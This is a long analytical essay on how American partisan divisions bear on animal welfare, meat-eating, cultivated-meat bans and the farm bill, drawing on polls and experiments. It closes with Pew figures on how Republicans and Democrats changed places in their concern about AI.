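The gap on fur is large, but most people in both parties accepted fur. The gap on animal testing is small enough to be sampling error in a poll the size of Gallup's 2026 survey, which interviewed about 1,000 adults. It is probably real, though, because polls keep finding a gap in the same direction. In May 2026, Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to accept both testing and fur (The Washington Times, 2026). The gap on testing is still much smaller than the gap on abortion.

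National opinion on animal testing has shifted by much more than the gap between the parties. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues* reports that 65% of Americans considered it morally acceptable in 2001, compared with 47% in 2025. That share fell to 45% in 2026, while 48% called testing morally wrong. *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*, by NAVS, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, notes that this was the first time opponents had outnumbered supporters in the poll.

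Both parties have probably contributed to this decline. Most Democrats accepted animal testing in an early round of Gallup's poll, but by 2025 most did not. Republicans are very unlikely to have started at 49%, because a national figure of 65% would then have required Democrats to be far more favorable to testing than Republicans. So opinion on testing has changed a lot without any sign of partisan sorting.

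Fur is harder to judge because the 2009 figures are old and a single year can mislead. National acceptance of fur rose from 54% to 61% between 2008 and 2009, but Gallup later reported that opinion was very close to its 2001 level.

Views on animal testing have also differed by country. In spring 2003, Gallup found that most Americans and Canadians considered medical testing on animals acceptable, while most Britons considered it wrong. Americans have since moved toward the majority British view. The comparison doesn't show whether British parties differed, but it does show that a majority can oppose animal testing in a country with quite different party politics.

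### Farm animals and wildlife

Most of the evidence on farm animals comes from people who want to protect them. Faunalytics, a nonprofit that does research for animal advocates, published several of the studies below. Its figures are useful, but it has an interest in showing that protecting animals is popular.

Faunalytics' *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States* describes a survey of 2,074 U.S. residents in August 2024. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform, and weighted the answers to match the population on education, income and political identity, among other things. Support for state laws was high for almost every kind of animal:

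| Proposed state law | Support |
|---|---|
| Give pigs room to stand up, turn around and stretch their legs | 90% |
| Make cruelty to wild animals a crime | 88% |
| Ban battery cages for egg-laying hens | 82% |
| Ban contests in which people kill wild animals | 82% |
| Ban octopus farming | 69% |

Federal versions of these laws were only slightly less popular, and 85.5% wanted to extend speed limits on ships to protect whales.

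Faunalytics gives no party breakdown, but 90% support for the law on pigs limits how far the parties can differ. If Republicans made up 30% of the weighted sample, at least two-thirds of them supported the law, even if everyone who didn't support it was a Republican. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 40% Republican support on battery cages and zero on octopus farming, so the parties could in principle be on opposite sides there.

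Faunalytics' *Bridging U.S. Conservative Values And Animal Protection* (2024) reports that 84% of conservatives, a group that overlaps heavily with Republicans, find keeping chickens in tiny cages unacceptable, and 76% would support a ban on confining farm animals. But only 56% would be open to supporting a ballot measure to improve farm animals' welfare. The questions differ in more than one way, so the drop has no single explanation, though it does suggest that some conservatives who dislike a practice hesitate to legislate against it. Faunalytics found that economic freedom had repeatedly come up as a reason for blocking animal protection bills, even though conservatives also value animal welfare.

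It also found that Republican legislators were most willing to protect pets. Bills on wildlife and farm animals had succeeded less often, although many Republicans had cosponsored or voted for them. In a 2023 Faunalytics study of 18 things people can do for animals, such as changing their diet, ordinary conservatives were less likely than moderates or liberals to do each one.

The 2024 survey also tested for pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that others do not share their opinion. While 86% of respondents supported a federal law against cruelty to wild animals, the average guess was that 62% of the public did. If their own answers were sincere, many Americans underestimate how many people agree with them, and politicians may make the same mistake. But people can tell a pollster they oppose cruelty without giving anything up, so the guess of 62% may better predict how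 people would vote after hearing a campaign against the law.

Americans don't give animal welfare much priority either. Respondents who ranked reducing animal suffering against issues such as healthcare and climate change gave it an average of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Only 14.5% felt they knew much about which animals in the country suffer most. Voters like these would be open to a clear signal from their party.

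### The conservative campaign against animal testing

Republican politicians have recently signaled support for protecting some animals. In December 2025, three members of President Trump's cabinet went on Lara Trump's television program to announce a campaign against dogfighting, puppy mills and animal testing. Attorney General Pam Bondi promised a "strike force" with designated prosecutors in every state (Fox News, *Trump Cabinet teams up to end animal abuse*). In February 2026, the Department of Agriculture announced a joint crackdown with three other departments on people who repeatedly mistreat dogs (USDA 2026). Kenny Torrella of Vox wrote that it is incredibly rare for policymakers at this level to commit to fighting animal cruelty (*American voters support animal welfare*, 2026).

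The administration has gone furthest on animal experiments. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, reports that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, has set aside $87 million to develop methods that do not use animals. The Food and Drug Administration has published a plan to phase out animal testing, and in January 2026 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency renewed the agency's commitment to ending such tests.

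Conservative activists had already been campaigning against animal experiments. Anthony Bellotti, a former Republican operative, founded the White Coat Waste Project, which presents the experiments as a waste of taxpayers' money. Someone can accept that argument without holding any other view associated with the animal rights movement. According to The New Republic, the group also links the experiments to Covid conspiracy theories and uses hormone studies in mice to make misleading claims about transgender research.

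People on both sides opposed Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin company that bred beagles for research. In April 2026 about 1,000 people, from anticapitalist vegans to conservative dog owners, tried to take more than 2,000 dogs from it. Police and guards drove them back with pepper spray and rubber bullets, and 27 people were arrested. The conservative podcaster Tomi Lahren had already praised the activists, and Lara Trump urged the company to make a deal. Ridglan soon agreed to release most of the dogs. Two cabinet members then put out a video celebrating a victory for animal welfare.

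Columnists on the right say voters want animal testing phased out. Townhall (2025) cites a Morning Consult poll in which 80% of adults agreed that the government should commit to a plan to phase out experiments on animals, and another study in which 66% of Republicans supported requiring companies to use alternatives to animal testing. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The public is done with animal testing. So why isn’t the government?* (2026), puts support for a phaseout above 85% in both parties.

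These figures are far higher than the 48% who told Gallup that medical testing on animals is wrong. Both results can be true, since someone may accept animal testing today and still want scientists to replace it. The groups that commission polls also have their own aims. Rise for Animals' *Inside the poll built to save an Oregon primate lab* criticizes an Ipsos survey that a pro-research coalition commissioned while fighting a plan to turn a primate laboratory into a sanctuary. Rise for Animals campaigns on the other side. Gallup's question about moral acceptability is a better guide to the trend, because Gallup has asked it every year and neither side commissioned it.

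The timing suggests that Republican leaders changed their voters' minds little, if at all. Acceptance of animal testing had been falling for more than 20 years before the cabinet took up the cause, and in May 2026 Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to accept it. The leaders seem to have found an issue on which their voters already nearly agreed with Democrats. This fits Zaller's point that leaders avoid cues they expect their supporters to reject.

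The campaign also leaves out most animals. Humane World Action Fund (2026), an advocacy group, praised the administration's record on experiments and puppy mills but accused federal agencies of trying to weaken protections for endangered wildlife, horses and farm animals. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, makes a similar complaint and notes that some conservatives bring up whales and eagles mainly to attack wind farms.

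The American Conservative argues that animal welfare can keep support in both parties as long as activists do not attach it to causes such as lab-grown meat and veganism, which many conservatives associate with the left.

### How people vote

Ballot measures are a harder test of support for animal protection than surveys, because opponents campaign against them and the result becomes law. Animal protection measures usually pass. Voters in 12 states have passed measures to protect farm animals, according to Faunalytics' *Both Democratic And Republican Voters Favor Politicians Who Support Animal Protection*. Legislators from both parties have also approved bans on caging hens in Colorado, Michigan, Oregon and Washington, according to Common Dreams (2021), a progressive site.

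Statewide totals don't show whether a measure divided the parties. California's Proposition 12, which sets minimum space requirements for pigs, calves and egg-laying hens, passed in November 2018 with nearly 63% of the vote. On the same day, the Democrat Gavin Newsom won the governorship with about 62%. Nearly all of the measure's support could have come from his voters, or it could have come from 70% of his voters and 52% of everyone else.

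Other results show more clearly that these measures draw support from both parties' voters. In Massachusetts in 2016, nearly 80% of voters approved Question 3, a similar law, while Hillary Clinton received about 60% of the state's presidential vote. Even if every Clinton voter supported the measure, close to half of the other voters must have supported it too. In Florida in 2018, 69% voted to ban greyhound racing, and the Republican Ron DeSantis became governor with just under half the vote. At least a third of his voters must have supported the ban, and the share was almost certainly higher, because some of his opponents' voters will have rejected it.

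Support can also collapse in a Democratic area. Before the 2024 vote on Measure J, which would have banned large livestock farms in Sonoma County, California, its organizers surveyed voters by phone, by text, online and in person. One organizer recalls in the forum discussion *Bad omens for US farmed animal policy work* that every method showed majority support. Voters then rejected the measure. Closing local farms is a much bigger step than giving pigs more space, and it would have hurt neighbors of Sonoma's Democrats.

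Politicians care less about whether a measure would pass than about whether supporting it would lose them their seats. Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* (2025) tested that risk with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented candidates who differ in several ways at once. Because the candidates' features vary independently, comparing how often candidates with and without a feature win isolates its effect. In a two-person race, candidates with a feature that made no difference would get about 50% of the vote.

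Faunalytics tested eight proposals on food and farming. The most popular, strengthening regulations to reduce the number of animals on factory farms, won candidates an expected 61% of the vote, with 70% among liberals, 58% among moderates and 55% among conservatives. The two least popular, at about 40%, were ending regulations that limit the number of animals on farms and giving meat companies more subsidies. Conservatives also disliked the subsidies.

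The 15-point difference between liberals and conservatives is one of degree, since candidates gained votes from both. Faunalytics grouped voters by ideology, though, and the gap between the parties could be somewhat smaller because both contain moderates. The invented candidates also faced none of the attacks that real ones might, such as a rival's ads about meat prices or a president telling Republicans that the regulations were a Democratic plot. Either might eliminate the 5-point advantage among conservatives.

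In the separate experiments that Faunalytics describes in *Both Democratic And Republican Voters Favor Politicians Who Support Animal Protection*, candidates lost support, especially among Republicans, mainly when they talked about eating less meat or came across as vegan. Talking about farm animal welfare did not have that effect. Voters seem to treat rules for farmers quite differently from criticism of what they eat themselves.

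### Pigs in Congress

Proposition 12 applies to all pork sold in California, wherever the pig lived. Farmers in Iowa or Missouri have to follow it if they want their pork sold there, which gives the pork industry a reason to want Congress to override it. The industry first challenged the law in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it 5 to 4 in 2023.

Two Republicans, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas and Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa, then introduced the Ending Agricultural Trade Suppression (EATS) Act. It did not pass, and in July 2025 Hinson introduced a successor, the Save Our Bacon Act. The new bill would stop states from imposing housing standards on livestock raised outside their borders, which would undo much of both Proposition 12 and Question 3, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*.

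Supporters of the act argue that farmers cannot work under different rules for each state, and cite a study that found prices for the affected products had risen by nearly 20% in California. Opponents reply that about 27% of producers already comply and that Congress should not overrule voters. Some farmers also oppose the act. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who campaigns against it, says he earns about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California than elsewhere (Moynihan, 2026, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*).

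Republicans included the act in the House version of the farm bill, a package of farm and food programs that Congress usually renews every five years. The House passed the bill on April 30, 2026, by 224 votes to 200, largely along party lines. In the Senate, the Republican chairman of the Agriculture Committee, John Boozman, left the act out. He supports it, but he told the farming channel RFD-TV that he had found no Democrat who did, and that pork producers had nothing to gain from a party-line vote (*Boozman Explains Why Prop 12 Was Left Out*).

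The votes on the farm bill are poor evidence of how the parties view pig welfare. The Senate committee approved Boozman's version in September by 12 votes to 11, again along party lines, as Amundson and Block (2026) reported for Humane World Action Fund. Every Democrat on the committee voted against the bill even though it left Proposition 12 alone. Their main objection was to cuts in SNAP, the federal program that helps poor families buy food. According to KMUW's *A Farm Bill needs rural and urban support* (2026), SNAP accounted for about three-quarters of the planned spending in the last farm bill, and the parties have fought over it for years.

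Boozman's failure to find a single Democratic supporter is better evidence of a party division, but Republicans are not united. Marshall withdrew his sponsorship of the act in June 2026. Lahren and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, worked to defeat it. Common Dreams' *The Farm Bill’s 'Save Our Bacon' Provision Attacks State's Rights and Voters*, an opinion piece against the act, claims that a bipartisan amendment to remove it had enough votes to pass the House, but that the Rules Committee prevented a vote.

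Protections for dogs met less resistance in the same bill. Zach Nunn, a Republican from Iowa, the biggest pork-producing state, proposed an amendment to protect dogs in puppy mills and held up a photograph of one that had died. A Michigan Democrat spoke in support, according to the ASPCA's *Farm Bill Moves Forward with Mixed Results for Animals*. Dog breeders have far less influence than the pork industry, which has led a coalition of 330 agricultural organizations in lobbying the Senate.

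Democrats don't have a strong record of standing up to that industry either. Open Philanthropy's *What do the US elections mean for farmed animals* argues that administrations of both parties have long favored factory farmers over animals. President Obama appointed Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, as agriculture secretary. Vilsack then spent four years lobbying for the dairy industry before President Biden appointed him again. Justin Marceau, a law professor who defends animal activists, told The New Republic that Democrats take voters who care about animals for granted.

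At the end of November 2026, the override was still in the House bill but not the Senate's. The farm bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and on December 4 *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* (Wyant, 2026) still listed livestock rules among the disagreements holding it up. If Congress adjourns without a deal, supporters of the override will have to start again under the Democratic majorities that take over both chambers in January.

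The parties are thus much more divided in Congress than in the surveys, where most people in both parties support giving pigs room to turn around. In Carmines and Stimson's account of how the parties split over race, politicians divided first and voters followed years later, so the present agreement among voters may not last. But voters follow only if they notice the division, and they could easily miss a few lines about pig housing in a bill that is mostly about food aid. Republicans who did notice would have heard Boozman support the override and Lahren oppose it.

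## How meat and veganism became signs of political identity

A person's diet is more likely to become a partisan marker than their opinion about farm rules, which other people rarely see. Republicans can vote for a law that gives pigs more room and still eat bacon. If they give up bacon, friends and relatives notice whenever they eat together, and those who ask why may take the answer as a criticism of their own diet.

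### Vegetarians and vegans by ideology

Few Americans are vegetarian, but liberals are much more likely to be than moderates or conservatives. In a July 2023 Gallup poll (*In U.S., 4% Identify as Vegetarian, 1% as Vegan*), 9% of liberals called themselves vegetarian, three times the rate among moderates and conservatives. In 2018, Gallup found rates of 11% among liberals, 3% among moderates and 2% among conservatives.

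These percentages come from very few people. Gallup interviewed 1,015 adults in 2023, according to Green Queen's *The Number of Vegans in the US Hits 10-Year Low* (2023). If a quarter of them were liberals, the 9% who were vegetarian amounted to about 23 people, and sampling error could easily move that figure by 3 points in either direction. The gap between liberals and conservatives is probably real, since it appeared in both years, but the fall among liberals from 11% to 9% could easily be sampling error. The 2023 sample included only about 10 vegans, too few to compare by political group, and Gallup warned that it could hardly detect any meaningful differences between groups.

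What people call themselves may also differ from what they eat. *How Many Vegetarians and Vegans Are There in the United States?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2025) reports a YouGov poll that asked 2,199 adults about foods instead of labels. It found that 3% never ate meat or fish, including 1% who also never ate dairy or eggs. The paper gives no figures by ideology, but 8% of city dwellers always or usually ate vegan meals, compared with 3% of people in rural areas. Cities lean Democratic, so part of any party gap in diet may come from where people live and what local shops and restaurants sell.

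You can infer more about someone's politics from learning that they are vegetarian than from learning that they eat meat. Suppose a quarter of adults are liberals, and that 9% of liberals and 3% of everyone else are vegetarian. Half of all vegetarians would then be liberals, so learning that a stranger is vegetarian would double the chance that they are liberal, from 25% to 50%. Learning that the stranger eats meat would lower it only to 24%.

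### Vegetarianism as a threat to tradition

Psychologists have tried to explain why people on the right tend to eat more meat. Dhont and Hodson (2014), in *Why do right-wing adherents engage in more animal exploitation and meat consumption?*, studied two traits that often go with right-wing views. Social dominance orientation is the approval of hierarchy between groups, and right-wing authoritarianism combines respect for tradition, submission to authority and aggression toward people who break norms.

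They note that eating meat is traditional and that more people in Western countries are cutting back on it. They argue that people who score high on either trait see this change as a threat to their culture and defend the tradition, partly by eating meat. People high in social dominance orientation also eat it because they tend to believe that humans are superior to animals and entitled to use them.

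Dhont and Hodson tested this on two groups of Belgian adults, of 260 and 489 people. They measured the sense of threat by asking how much people agreed with eight statements, such as that vegetarians were ruining family celebrations or that the vegetarian movement was too involved in politics. They also asked whether people believed humans were superior to animals and how often they ate meat.

Both traits were weakly correlated with eating more meat. In the first group, the correlation with meat consumption was 0.28 for social dominance orientation and 0.26 for authoritarianism, and the second group's figures were almost the same. A correlation of 0.28 means the trait accounts for about 8% of the variation in how often people eat meat. The sense of threat was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.52 in the two groups.

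Dhont and Hodson tested whether beliefs about threat and human superiority could explain the link by holding both beliefs constant. They also held authoritarianism constant when testing social dominance orientation, and vice versa. In the first group, the association between social dominance orientation and meat consumption, corrected for measurement error, fell from 0.36 to 0.04. The association for authoritarianism fell from 0.38 to 0.17, which was no longer statistically significant. In the second group, they also held constant how much people liked the taste, look and smell of meat, and the results were similar. So people on the right do not seem to eat more meat merely because they enjoy it more, although enjoyment predicted meat consumption better than anything else in the study.

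Most people in these surveys did not feel threatened by vegetarians. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average threat score was 2.1 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. The second group was unusual in that Dhont and Hodson recruited some of its members through an organization that promotes eating less meat, and 46% of the group was pescatarian, vegetarian or vegan.

### Does the sense of threat make people eat meat?

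The Belgian surveys can't show whether feeling threatened makes people eat more meat, because they measured everything at once. The two would also be correlated if people who eat a lot of meat got tired of defending it and came to see vegetarians as a threat. In either case, holding the sense of threat constant would weaken the link between right-wing traits and eating meat. Something else, such as growing up on a cattle farm, could also produce all three. Dhont and Hodson suggested that later researchers could test the causal claim by heightening people's sense of threat in an experiment.

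Leite, Dhont and Hodson (2018) followed 219 Americans for 16 months, according to a summary on TABLE, a platform for research on food systems. People who believed more strongly in human superiority were more likely to later exclude all kinds of animals from moral concern. Those who felt more threatened by vegetarianism were more likely to later exclude animals such as cows and pigs and, unexpectedly, chimpanzees and dolphins. This makes it more plausible that the beliefs come first. But something else could have influenced both the beliefs and the exclusion, and people who exclude cows from moral concern don't necessarily eat more beef.

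*The vegan resistance*, an article in the British magazine The Psychologist, draws on MacInnis and Hodson, among others, to argue that people who feel threatened by the rise of vegetarianism respond by eating more meat, caring less about farm animals and expressing more prejudice against vegetarians and vegans. Reviewing the same research in *Why don't politicians talk about meat?*, Saha (2023) notes that people find vegans more threatening if they gave up animal products for the sake of animals or the environment than if they did it for their health. Since all of these vegans eat the same food, people seem to be bothered by the moral reason, which implies that everyone else should give up meat too.

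Part of the gap in diet may simply reflect conservatives getting less support for avoiding meat. Hodson and Earle found that conservatives who give up meat are more likely than liberals to go back to it, because they care less about social justice and get less support from other people. Hodson told VegNews, a vegan magazine, that liberals mostly spend time with other liberals and so find more people who support avoiding meat. A diet that is rare in a group can stay rare for lack of support alone, even if nobody there dislikes vegetarians. The evidence on support would be weaker if people described it only after they had started eating meat again, since they might remember less help than they had.

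None of this research measured loyalty to an American party. Dhont and Hodson found the pattern in Belgium, which suggests that it does not depend on what American politicians say. So Republican politicians who attack vegan food are probably appealing to a feeling that some of their voters already had.

### Accusations about hamburgers

Meat was a political risk before it became a sign of party identity. In 1946 President Truman capped the price of meat, a shortage followed, and the Democrats lost control of Congress in what became known as the "Beefsteak Election". Voters were angry simply because they couldn't buy meat.

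Republicans now accuse Democrats of wanting to take meat away. Sebastian Gorka, a former aide to President Trump, said so at a conservative conference in 2019, and other Republicans have said the same about Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In 2022 Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas promised never to eat a fake burger made in a lab and warned that anyone who ate too many would "turn into a SOCIALIST DEMOCRAT."

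Democrats have given almost no cue against meat. Saha points out that the Green New Deal, the climate plan most associated with the party's left, never mentions beef, livestock or animal agriculture. Cory Booker, Jamie Raskin and Adam Schiff are all vegan or vegetarian, yet none of them had made meat or animal rights part of a campaign platform. Capture usually starts when the parties take opposite positions, but on meat Republicans have largely supplied both, by announcing their own and attributing the opposite one to Democrats.

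### Bans on cultivated meat

In 2023 the federal government allowed two California companies to sell cultivated chicken, and two restaurants briefly served it. The next year Florida and Alabama became the first states to ban the manufacture and sale of cultivated meat. Florida made violations a misdemeanor and let officials revoke the permits of restaurants that broke the ban, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. Six more states have since passed restrictions.

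| State | Year passed | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2024 | Ban |
| Alabama | 2024 | Ban |
| Mississippi | 2025 | Ban |
| Montana | 2025 | Ban |
| Nebraska | 2025 | Ban |
| Indiana | 2025 | Moratorium until June 30, 2027 |
| Texas | 2025 | Ban on sales until September 2027 |
| South Dakota | 2026 | Moratorium until June 30, 2031 |

Hardly anyone in these states could have bought cultivated meat anyway. Nobody in the United States was producing it for sale in April 2026, according to a legislative tracker cited in Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*. A grocery store in Berkeley had sold some for one day the previous November. Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* describes the product as a plant-based meatball containing cultivated pork fat, priced at $13.99 for eight.

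Supporters of the bans talk about both farmers' incomes and a way of life. Governor Ron DeSantis presented Florida's law as protection for the state's farmers (DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal*, 2026). His agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, said there were "fights worth having now, and for future generations of Floridians" and called the products untested and synthetic (Southeast AgNet's *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge*, 2026). In South Dakota, the Republican representative Julie Auch told colleagues that livestock production was a way of life and praised "wholesome meat raised the way God intended" (Custer County Chronicle's *Lawmakers fail to override two Rhoden vetoes*).

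These speeches sound a lot like the statements in Dhont and Hodson's survey, several of which were about customs and one about the economy. But a speech shows only what a politician expects the audience to like.

The bans have also become part of a national Republican program. Perishable News' *States Try to Snuff Out Lab-Grown Meat Before It Really Starts* (2026) notes that the federal health department's website lists them as examples of Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s "Make America Healthy Again" movement. All eight states had Republican governors when they adopted the bans.

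### Republicans and ranchers who object

Ranchers' organizations in South Dakota did not want a ban on cultivated meat, which suggests that the bans do not exist only to protect ranchers. In early 2026 the legislature passed Auch's bill, which would have permanently banned cultivated meat by classifying it as an adulterated food. Governor Larry Rhoden, a Republican, vetoed it in February. The South Dakota Cattlemen's Association (2026) applauded him for standing up to "government overreach". The state's Farm Bureau and its Stockgrowers Association also supported the veto, according to KOTA Radio.

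The cattlemen's association said that cultivated products were no competition for real beef. It also objected to the bill because ranchers depend on shoppers trusting federal food inspection, and the bill would have declared a federally approved food to be adulterated. "We are not afraid to compete in a fair and open marketplace," the association wrote in a statement quoted in Green Queen's *South Dakota Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Ban Cultivated Meat*.

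This is good evidence that the demand for a permanent ban did not come from organized ranchers, but economic interests may still have mattered. South Dakota had already required clear labels on cultivated meat and barred the state from funding it, and the association cited those safeguards as a reason for its confidence. The farm groups also supported Rhoden's alternative, a five-year moratorium, which keeps competitors out until 2031. Individual ranchers may have wanted more than their organizations did.

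Republicans in the legislature were divided too. The Rapid City Post (2026) reports that Auch's bill passed the House 45 to 22 and the Senate 18 to 16. Democrats held only 6 seats in the House and 3 in the Senate, so at least 16 Republican representatives and 13 Republican senators must have voted against it. Rhoden had already signed the moratorium when the House voted on overriding the veto. The override failed 32 to 32, short of the 47 votes it needed.

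The same disagreement appeared in Kentucky, where a committee approved a similar ban in February 2026. WKU Public Radio's *Republicans seek to ban lab-grown meat before it hits Kentucky shelves* (2026) describes the debate. The Republican sponsor, Ryan Dotson, spoke of "time-tested cattle eating grass in the sunlight" and cited the state's 48,000 farmers who produce animal protein. Another Republican, Kim Holloway, voted no because she thought the market should decide. Matthew Koch, a Republican who farms cattle, doubted that a total ban was right but voted yes to keep the discussion going. Kentucky was not among the states with a ban in November.

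Democrats who opposed the bans did not sound enthusiastic about cultivated meat. Adam Moore, a Democrat on the Kentucky committee, argued that the state allowed cigars, which cause cancer, and that his neighbor should be free to buy cultivated meat, but added that he had no desire to eat it himself. Rhoden, a Republican governor, took care to say much the same in his veto letter, telling legislators "you won't catch me eating these products", as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium* reports. He could oppose the ban on free-market grounds, but he seems to have thought it wise to make clear that he wasn't the kind of person who eats cultivated meat.

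Some Republicans would eat cultivated meat. Bruce Friedrich, who promotes alternatives to conventional meat, recalls in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026) that members of Congress from both parties attended a cultivated-meat dinner in Washington in March 2025. A Michigan Republican who had tried cultivated salmon earlier that day said his taste buds were dancing.

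Cultivated meat is therefore only partly a partisan issue. Republicans have passed all the bans, and they describe the product as an attack on a group of people and their traditions. But a sizable minority of Republican legislators has resisted the bans, and Democrats have not taken up cultivated meat as a cause. These votes also show only how politicians divide. Republican voters may oppose cultivated meat out of loyalty, or they may never have thought much about it.

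### Economic motives in court

Whether the bans protect ranchers or express a political identity matters legally. UPSIDE Foods, one of the two California companies that sold cultivated chicken in 2023, is suing Florida. Its main argument was originally that federal poultry law overrides the ban. In March 2026 a federal appeals court found that this argument would probably fail and let Florida keep enforcing the ban while the case continues. Judge Andrew Brasher compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat (Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal*, 2026).

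UPSIDE's remaining claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that prevents states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or overburdening trade between states. The company cites remarks by DeSantis and Simpson as proof that Florida's only aim was to protect its cattle industry, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban* (2026). But Judge Mark Walker, who is hearing the case, wrote in 2025 that the ban might not benefit the state's meat producers at all.

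UPSIDE and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, also challenged Texas's ban the day after it took effect. In January 2026 a federal judge allowed their Commerce Clause claim to proceed (Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban*, 2026) but refused to suspend the ban in the meantime (Texas Scorecard).

These lawsuits give politicians a reason to defend the bans by talking about safety or tradition, because a governor who says a ban protects local ranchers gives the other side's lawyers evidence. Speeches made after 2024 may therefore exaggerate how much the bans are about identity. All eight restrictions were still in place in late November 2026. The Texas and Indiana laws will expire in 2027 unless legislators extend them.

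### Which part of the cause voters punish

Saha's candidate experiments, which Faunalytics summarized, test more directly what voters object to. She had 1,872 Americans read a speech by an invented candidate, Tom Larson, who was running for president in their own party's primary. Some read a basic version. Others read the same speech with an extra paragraph that called for reducing the nation's reliance on meat and dairy because of climate change, reducing its reliance on gasoline-powered vehicles for the same reason, or setting limits on how people may treat animals, particularly farm animals. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to vote for Larson.

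The paragraph on meat lowered his rating by 0.58 points on average, while the one on farm animals made no significant difference. The effects varied by party:

| Extra paragraph | Effect among Democrats | Effect among Republicans | Difference between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less meat and dairy | −0.20 | −1.08 | 0.88 |
| Fewer gasoline-powered vehicles | +0.44 | −0.33 | 0.77 |
| Protection for farm animals | +0.23 | −0.11 | 0.34 |

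The farm-animal paragraph had no statistically significant effect among Republicans or Democrats, and the meat paragraph had none among Democrats. With samples of this size, Saha could have missed a loss of up to about 0.4 points among Republicans from talking about farm animals, but not one as large as the loss from talking about meat.

The parties differed almost as much over cars as over meat. Larson scored 0.65 points lower among Democrats and 0.75 points lower among Republicans when talking about meat instead of cars. Much of the partisan reaction may therefore have been to climate policy, and members of both parties may also have disliked being told to eat less meat. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out some extra Republican hostility to the message about meat.

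The speeches also differed in what they asked for. The speech on meat called on the nation to eat differently and recommended plant-based foods and "artificial meats". The speech on farm animals asked for unspecified limits on the use of animals, so a voter could agree with it without changing their habits. Testing a speech that asked people to eat less meat for the animals' sake would show whether the reason or the request causes the damage.

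Economic interests may matter as well. The paragraph on meat lowered Larson's score by 1.35 points among rural respondents and 0.43 among urban ones. Rural Americans are more likely to depend on livestock for a living, but they are also more likely to be Republicans, and Saha's comparison does not separate the two explanations. Farmers can organize without relying much on party identity. In the Netherlands, a government plan to cut livestock numbers by a third led to a sweeping victory for a small farmers' party in the 2023 local elections.

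In her other experiment, which left out climate, Saha asked 857 people to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose profiles included their diet, their pets and their views on animal rights. Strong support for animal rights raised a candidate's chance of winning by 17 percentage points compared with no support, and keeping rescued farm animals raised it by 9 points compared with having no pets. Being vegan lowered it by 6 points compared with having no dietary restrictions. Republicans chose vegan candidates 43% of the time and Democrats 49%, but Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly over candidates who strongly supported animal rights.

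Republican voters in this experiment rewarded concern for animals but punished the diet that often goes with it. This fits the finding that people object to vegans who are vegan for moral reasons, if they object to being criticized for their own habits.

Cultivated meat doesn't quite fit this explanation, because its defenders want people to be able to keep eating meat without killing animals. The bans suggest that an issue can also become partisan when something new threatens to replace a familiar way of life, and when politicians link it to people their voters already dislike. Jackson's joke about the lab burger made such a link. It relied entirely on who his followers imagined would eat one, and had nothing to do with animals.

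Opposition to veganism could still spread to animal protection. Saha notes that most ethical vegans are on the left, which gives some support to The American Conservative's warning against tying animal welfare to veganism.

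## How Democrats and Republicans changed places on AI

In 2021, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did, but by 2026 Democrats worried more. Far fewer Americans had thought much about AI in 2021 than about meat, which they had opinions on long before any politician attacked a vegan burger.

### The same question from 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

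| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | 14 points, Republicans more concerned |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | 14 points, Republicans more concerned |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | 13 points, Republicans more concerned |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | 9 points, Republicans more concerned |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 1 point, Democrats more concerned |
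| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | 7 points, Democrats more concerned |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI familiar, concern about AI jumped nationally. It rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties hardly changed. After 2023, Republican concern fell by 10 points and Democratic concern rose by 10, while the national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

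The gap was smaller in 2026 than in 2021, so party now predicts less well whether someone worries about AI. Only 10% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats were more excited than concerned in 2026, so the parties are not split between fear and enthusiasm. Most of the Republicans who were not mainly concerned said they felt both equally.

Nearly all the change in concern about AI since 2023 came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly in the rest of either party. If liberals are half of all Democrats, their 18-point rise would have raised the party's figure by 9 points, which is almost all of its change.

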